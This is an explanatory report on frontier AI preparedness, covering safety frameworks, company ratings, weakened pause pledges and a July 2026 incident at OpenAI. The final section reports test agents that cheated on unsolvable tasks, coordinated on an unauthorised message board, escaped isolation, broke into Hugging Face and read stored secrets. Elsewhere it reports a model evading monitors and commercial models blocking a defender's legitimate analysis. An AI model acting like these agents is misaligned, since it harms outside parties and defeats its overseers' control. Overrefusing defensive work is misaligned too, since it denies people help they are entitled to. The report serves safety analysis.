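# Whether the AI industry can manage the near-term risks of frontier AI, and which institutions could fill the gaps in preparedness

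## What preparedness means and why it may fall short

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can write prose and code and answer advanced biology questions, whereas older AI systems each did one job. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out long tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leading developers.

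A near-term risk is a serious harm that could come from existing models or from those likely to appear within about two years. Of these risks, companies and governments worry most about cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control over AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it.

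The evidence is firmest for cyberattacks. Models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use such tools, though Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The risk from biological weapons is harder to judge. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build a weapon, but nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities for this. Their evidence predates December 2025, and the best systems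 improve from month to month, so this judgement is weak reassurance about today's agents.

### The steps of preparedness

Preparedness is the ability to foresee, prevent, detect, report, investigate, contain and recover from serious harm. Different organisations control different steps.

| Step | What it takes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Tests for dangerous abilities; study of how an attack would unfold | Developers, and any outside testers they let in |
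| Prevent | Safeguards on the model; repairs to vulnerable software; screening of DNA orders | Developers, software maintainers, DNA suppliers |
| Detect | Watching users and agents for misuse; spotting intrusions and outbreaks | Developers, cloud providers, network operators, health services |
| Report | Warning those who can act | Developers and victims, under whatever rules a regulator sets |
| Investigate | Access to logs, models and staff | Developers hold the records; regulators and outsiders need a legal or contractual right to them |
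| Contain | Withdrawing a model; cutting off computing power; isolating networks; quarantine | Developers, cloud providers, network operators, emergency services |
| Recover | Restoring systems from backups; treating the sick from stockpiles | Infrastructure operators, health and emergency services, governments |

Developers are the main actors in the top rows of the table but don't appear in the bottom ones. Suppose that an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in the software that runs a hospital's records. The AI developer may notice and close the attacker's account, but the software's maintainer has to write the fix, the hospital has to install it, and the ambulance service has to take patients elsewhere in the meantime. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer can't even cut off the attacker's access, because the attacker has a private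 copy that no one can recall.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its developer's limits, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. An outside assessor is an organisation independent of the developer that examines the developer's models, records or safety claims. Two government bodies test frontier models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

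### Two explanations and a test

Miles Brundage had advised OpenAI's executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In his 2024 essay *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world was not ready either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would hardly dispute this. He left open whether companies and governments were on track to be ready in time. The essay is about increasingly capable AI in general, so it is not evidence about any particular failure in 2026. It is useful here because the labs' lack of readiness and the world's point to different explanations of poor preparation.

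Preparedness may fall short for two reasons. One is a firm shortfall, a gap that one company could close by itself, at a cost it could bear, by adopting good practice. For example, a developer has a firm shortfall if it keeps poor logs of what its agents do while a rival keeps good ones. The other is a system shortfall, a gap that remains when each company acts alone, because closing it would put a company at a competitive disadvantage or because the needed capacity lies outside the companies.

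The cases that follow are sorted by who would have to act to close the gap in preparedness: one company, all of them, or someone outside the industry. This test was devised for these cases and is not taken from any standard. If a company could close its own gap by adopting the best existing practice, the shortfall is that company's, even if every rival falls short in the same way. If a company that acted alone would lose business and the danger would remain, all companies need to act. If every company adopted the best practice and hospitals still lacked backups, or a regulator still lacked inspectors, someone outside the industry would need to act.

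The test matters partly because companies have an interest in blaming a system shortfall, which excuses them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and cites a collective action problem as the reason. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had been able to introduce one tier of safeguards, aimed chiefly at chemical and biological weapons, alone and at reasonable cost. It warned that stronger tiers might prove impossible without collective action. It also cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against model theft was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a plausible boundary between the two kinds of shortfall. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent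 analysis, points out that the previous policy had presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as commitments Anthropic would meet by itself. A company that turns a commitment into an industry-wide recommendation may be right about the economics, but it also leaves itself with fewer commitments to meet.

### Why companies may underinvest

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most developed argument for a system-wide shortfall in preparedness. It starts from the fact that prevention sometimes fails, however good it is. A safeguard that stops 99% of serious attempts still lets through ten in a thousand. Yet the companies' frameworks deal mostly with prevention, through tests, release conditions and limits on use. They include little on how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together after a failure.

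Mengesha attributes this to incentives. The benefits of a shared safeguard are spread across competitors, infrastructure operators and the public, while the costs fall on whoever slows a release, narrows a product or pays for standby capacity. Companies profit from speed and market share, so they spend less on the capacity to absorb shocks than society would want. They also have a reason to stay vague about when they will stop, since a published rule would limit their options with regulators and rivals. Without steady funding, the capacity decays, and warning systems turn into occasional check-ins.

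For example, five firms might each decide whether to spend 10 on a shared safeguard, such as a common system for warning of attacks. Each contribution yields 3 to every firm, including the one that paid.

- A firm that pays alone spends 10 and gets back 3, a loss of 7.
- If all five pay, each receives 5 × 3 = 15 for its 10 and gains 5.
- If four pay and one holds back, the four receive 12 for their 10 and gain 2 each, while the fifth collects 12 for nothing.

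Every firm would be better off if all contributed than if none did. But a firm's own contribution returns only 3 to it, whatever the others do, so it is always better off by 7 if it doesn't contribute. As a result, no firm contributes, and each misses out on a gain of 5. If each contribution also prevented 20 in damage to the public, the total loss would be larger, but the firms would make the same decision because none of them would receive that benefit.

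A firm will switch to contributing if the expected penalty for not contributing is above 7. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 20 is therefore enough if the firm has a 50% chance of being caught (20 × 0.5 = 10), but not if the chance is 25% (20 × 0.25 = 5). Even a large fine has little effect if the regulator has no inspectors to catch firms that don't contribute.

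Brundage describes a slightly different problem, in which companies cut corners partly because they assume that others will and have no way to check. Suppose that the safeguard works only if all five firms pay, in which case each receives 15. A firm that trusts the other four to pay will want to pay too, because it gains 5 by doing so and nothing by holding back. But it should pay only if it puts the chance that all four will pay above two in three, since 15 × ⅔ equals its cost of 10. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to pay, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just too low, so the firm holds back even though every firm is probably willing to pay. Proof of what the others are doing would help more here than a fine. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation with a similar result, in which joint investment collapsed once players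 were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, and proposes a public registry of response plans partly to reduce this kind of doubt.

The model fits real companies badly in one respect. In the model, a firm that contributes 10 gets only a share of the common benefit, but real firms also face lawsuits, damage to their reputations and customers who ask about security before they sign. If a firm expects contributing to save it 4 in legal costs and bring in 4 in extra business, it gains 8 more than the model allows, which is enough to make contributing worthwhile even if no other firm does. Anthropic's affordable tier of safeguards suggests that some protections are like this. The model's argument also doesn't apply to measures that mostly benefit the company taking them, such as its own incident drills.

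These private motives are stronger for some risks than for others, though. Bengio and colleagues note that the law on negligence, contracts and crime already applies to AI companies. But victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice when responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that built a product on it and the person who used it. Companies lose reputation over failures that customers can see. Brundage grants that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways but doubts that they are enough for risks that are novel, diffuse or very unlikely but very large. Most near-term risks of frontier AI are of at least one of these kinds.

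The underinvestment argument holds for some safeguards and fails for others, so each safeguard has to be assessed by who pays for it and who benefits. Mengesha also argues from incentives, and does not measure any company's spending or show how much preparedness a better-designed market would produce.

### Who is responsible and who is exposed

If the incentives are as skewed as this suggests, the people who could reduce the risks should differ from those who would suffer from them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about this. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in several rounds. Participants answered in September 2025, saw the spread of answers and their peers' reasons, and could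 revise their own answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 people. Participants rated only the risks within their expertise, out of 24 kinds, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3. The vulnerability ratings were almost the reverse, with users and the affected public at 4 or 5, developers at 3 or 4, and providers of computing power and data at about 2. Saeri and colleagues observe that the same split exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients face the danger but engineers and regulators are responsible for safety. Those industries address this split with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which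 are new or missing for AI.

The low rating for computing providers matters because a cloud company can cut off a runaway AI agent or a criminal customer faster than any government ministry. Cloud companies face little danger from most AI risks, and the experts think they bear comparatively little responsibility for them.

The specialists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Their average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21% if organisations and governments carried on as before, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with such efforts. All 24 risks were still put at 5% or more.

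These percentages are less trustworthy than the ranking of who is responsible. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who tend to give higher odds of disaster than practised forecasters do, and those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The financial threshold also means that a single very expensive cyberattack would count even if nobody died. Finally, "pragmatic efforts" did not refer to a fixed set of measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

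Saeri and colleagues read the results as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the loss while society benefits. Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The survey is consistent with that reading but did not test it. It also combined three meanings of responsibility, namely who ought to act, who is able to, and whose inaction causes the harm. A rating of 5 for governments may mean that they have the tools or only that they have the duty, so it does not show whether they could close a gap if they tried.

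### How much safeguards help

All of this assumes that the best existing practices work when adopted. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that they do. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but patchy incident reporting and monitoring made it hard to tell how much those practices reduced risk or whether companies applied them consistently. There were no standard external audits. Pre-release tests had become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests. Attacks on models' safeguards succeeded less often than before, but users could still sometimes get forbidden help by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

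The usual answer is to layer defences so that one catches what another misses. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through only one in a thousand if they fail independently. If the attempts that get past one layer also get past the others, the three let through one in ten, no better than a single layer. Only testing against determined attackers can show which case is closer to the truth for a given model.

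Some gaps therefore fit neither explanation neatly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into those that lack scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established methods of managing risk, and those where everyone agrees what to do but implementation falls short. A company can fairly be blamed for poor implementation, but it cannot adopt a best practice that nobody has found. It can still pay for research to find one, and research that every rival may use is a shared safeguard of the kind the five firms declined to fund.

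The evidence is even weaker for the bottom rows of the table. Bengio and colleagues found little research on whether measures to absorb and recover from AI-related shocks work, and they found that the benefits are again spread widely and the incentives to pay are weak. They report that UK AISI's grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is by far the largest commitment to resilience that they list, but resilience to AI is one of several causes it covers.

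## The companies' own safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces safety frameworks to 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea and Anthropic adopted the first one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California and the European Union have since based legal duties on them. Most work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, adds safeguards if a model has it, and then decides whether to release the model.

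### From threshold to release

OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow, because one of its models recently went through every step. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes known routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice real help in making a known threat, and Critical if it lets an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

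OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that signals the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best tools available. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If they need more evidence, they can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

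Astra was the first Critical model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen the answers in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did well again and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

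The process slowed OpenAI's training and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. These measures were not all due to the framework, since OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to a July incident in which other OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

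The weak point is the standard Astra had to meet. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the update, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. OpenAI could reply that until then it only suspected Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and that it had tightened its rules in the meantime. But the 2025 framework gave outsiders no Critical standard against which to check OpenAI's judgement.

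The safeguards had improved but were far from complete. In a test of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI backed up those refusals with further filters. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

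Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds meant to give early warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the model reaches that level, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For cyberattacks and weapons, however, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, whereas OpenAI requires them during development once a model is Critical.

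Anthropic has dropped its fixed lists of controls for future models. Instead, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, and it publishes its own reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two concern the automation of research and AI systems in a position to sabotage important work. None concerns cyberattacks, although they are the near-term risk with the strongest evidence and both rivals have a threshold for them. Anthropic handles risks outside the policy through other measures, such as its rules for users. It could adopt a cyber threshold without waiting for anyone else, so the omission is the company's own shortfall.

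### Who can stop a release

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts and, in some cases, outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | The chief executive or a delegate | A board committee reviews decisions, and the board can reverse them |
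| Google DeepMind | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | "The appropriate governance function" | Escalation procedures, without named people or bodies |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and, with the chief executive, approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, ordinarily learn of these decisions after they are made. The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but this power is weaker than a veto.

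OpenAI's leaders appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which does the testing. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Google (2026), a separate document from the framework, identifies Google DeepMind's decision-making body as the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. Even so, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

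None of the three frameworks gives a regulator or an outside assessor the power to stop a release. A company could still give its own safety staff a binding veto immediately. This would have almost no downside for the company until the staff used the veto, and then the downside would be a delay like the one OpenAI accepted with Astra.

### How nine companies compare

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index averages their letter grades into a score, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

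| Company | Overall (score) | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
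| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies facing the same competition got very different grades. In governance, Anthropic received a B and four companies failed. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Competition alone can't explain this spread, so much of it must come from the companies' own choices.

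The reviewers' advice to the weaker companies supports the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute describes the recommended improvements as needing relatively modest effort. The reviewers tell DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have no published framework, to write one and to set up a whistleblower policy. At xAI they found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Rivals already do better on these points, so the shortfalls are specific to these companies.

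In existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping much more capable AI under control, no company got more than a D+ and six failed. The reviewers credited some efforts, such as Anthropic's filters against misuse and Google DeepMind's monitoring, but judged them "entirely inadequate". The companies may share this failure because fixing it would put them at a competitive disadvantage or because nobody knows how to fix it, and the grades don't show which. The lack of a known remedy is one of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues identified.

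The leading companies share some weaknesses that each could fix on its own. The reviewers told Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, get independent audits and clarify who has the authority to halt a release. They also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. None of the four would lose customers to the others by clarifying who can halt a release. Measurable thresholds are harder to set, at least in biology, where researchers still disagree about how much a model's advice helps a novice in a real laboratory.

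The ranking is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the bottom four companies in the ranking, did not respond to the survey. Careless companies may be less likely to answer surveys, or the reviewers may have given low grades where they had little information. They would have difficulty telling a company with good private safeguards and poor disclosure from one with no safeguards.

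The panel was also not a neutral sample of experts. Axios notes that several members are prominent for their concern about advanced AI, and two of the seven founded advocacy groups. This probably affects the existential safety grades most, because they depend on how large a reviewer thinks the danger is. It matters less for checkable facts, such as whether a company has published a framework.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This reply is partly convincing for ordinary business use, but a malicious user can remove the controls from a copy that Mistral can't withdraw. The reply also doesn't justify Mistral's lack of a full framework.

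The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the release of Astra, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's failure in July or its delays in August.

### The weakened pledges to pause

The reviewers directed some of their sharpest criticism at the leading companies. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, which the reviewers called "moving goalposts". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

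Anthropic's change to its framework is the best documented. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. A version of this promise stayed in the policy until February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

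- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

In the most common situation, which falls between these two, several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless or secretive. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026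 it added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That was always true, and it creates no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

OpenAI's framework still instructs the company to halt at the Critical level, but it also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI did not rely on this provision when it explained the release of Astra.

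Google DeepMind's conditions are looser. The company argues that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When judging whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider that similar models with few safeguards are already public. It may also accept weaker security against model theft if this matches how others protect comparable models. Meta's new framework has more detail on identifying risks, but the reviewers criticized Meta, among others, for weakened pledges.

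The companies argue that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can simply use another. How far this is true depends on what attackers do. Suppose that 1,000 people want help with an attack, and that two equally capable models are available, one that stops 60% of them and one that stops 99%. If everyone tries only the less protected model, 400 get help, and the other model's safeguards make no difference. If everyone tries both, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently, both models stop 59.4% of them (60% × 99%), and 406 get help. If the more careful company then relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 61%, just above its rival's level, both models stop 36.6%, and 634 get help. The company would still be "more protective" than its rival, but 228 more attackers would get help. OpenAI's condition about the overall risk should rule this out, but a condition that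 only required a company to match or slightly beat its worst rival would allow it.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because an agent that escapes from one company is dangerous whatever that company's rivals do. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration for misuse but not for misaligned models or automated research, though its clause about matching rivals' security applies to all three.

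One company can manage a short pause to repair safeguards, as OpenAI showed in August, so a company that refuses even that has a firm shortfall. An open-ended pause is different because rivals could overtake the company while the danger remained. That obstacle is a system shortfall, which explains the interest in a joint slowdown. The old pledges covered both kinds of pause. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise of short pauses and made only the long ones depend on its competitors.

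### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

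Either of two developments would meet the threshold. One is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

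Anthropic had found an earlier version of this test hard to apply. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later and has since revised the threshold twice. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress run out.

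Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically test its models' behavior. It must also get an outside review, and ask for the findings to be published, if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section. It is unclear whether the review requirement already applies to any existing model, because Anthropic based its finding on future ones.

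None of these duties requires Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model. Anthropic recommends that all developers at this level be able to show that even their own chief executive could not misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, and that their security could withstand well-resourced attackers. But it does not promise to meet those standards unilaterally. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if safeguards were missing at a new danger level. Under the present policy, crossing the threshold led to a public disclosure and more scrutiny, and a delay would follow only in the two situations involving competitors.

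Those situations require Anthropic to know how its rivals compare, and the companies measure research acceleration differently. OpenAI sets its Critical level at progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. If automated research tripled the pace at all three companies, Anthropic would probably be over its threshold, OpenAI would be below its threshold for speed, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the acceleration was substantial.

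## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Safety frameworks mostly govern which models a company may release. But in July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents it was only testing, most of which ran on a research model it never planned to release. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators make it possible to follow the incident through each step of preparedness.

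### The test and the missed warnings

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and they were not supposed to communicate with one another.

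The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI counted 198 tasks that none of its models had solved. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

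The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. The service then became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and others had used exposed login tokens to create files on Hugging Face. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access.

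Two stronger warnings followed. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told JFrog, the software's developer, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Early the next day agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board.

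OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI staff had seen the board twice, in May and June, so if this account is right, the information did not reach the people who needed it before the tests restarted.

### The attack and its discovery

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group, while a few declined.

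The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and had administrator-level access to parts of them by the next day. They ran commands on 41 servers, read a limited amount of private data and copied four private code repositories. The attack faded on 12 and 13 July after many of the agents' runs had ended. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, and the investigators could not establish why so many runs ended at once.

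Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

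OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received its own alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about agents that were attacking its internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told the company, nine days after the first break-in. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same attack.

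OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the research model and closely related models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself. A leftover version from the same family stayed in use until 29 July. The break-in was not a loss of control in the full sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it found them.

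OpenAI's early statements were incomplete. OpenAI (2026) first described the test environment as highly isolated and attributed the agents' behaviour to a narrow search for test answers. A week later it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was still notifying. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that an OpenAI spokesperson, under pressure to release more, had promised a technical report but given no date. The report came out 36 days after the first announcement, and the public learned of the May warnings only in August.

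### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the technical report, calls the incident a "warning shot" and concedes that it should never have happened. OpenAI blames both the models and its own safeguards. It had sometimes rewarded models during training for cheating and probing their surroundings, which probably made both behaviours more common. It had also trained agents to work in teams, and some learned to collaborate where they were not supposed to.

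OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped the attack. It used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When it repeated the tests with the standard instructions and software that its customers' agents use, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

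Both results are probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI obtained them after the incident, using monitors it had improved with what it learned. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue. The most important remedy may therefore be a new rule about when to pause work. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If responders had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have stopped the tests by about 13:00, well before the agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43.

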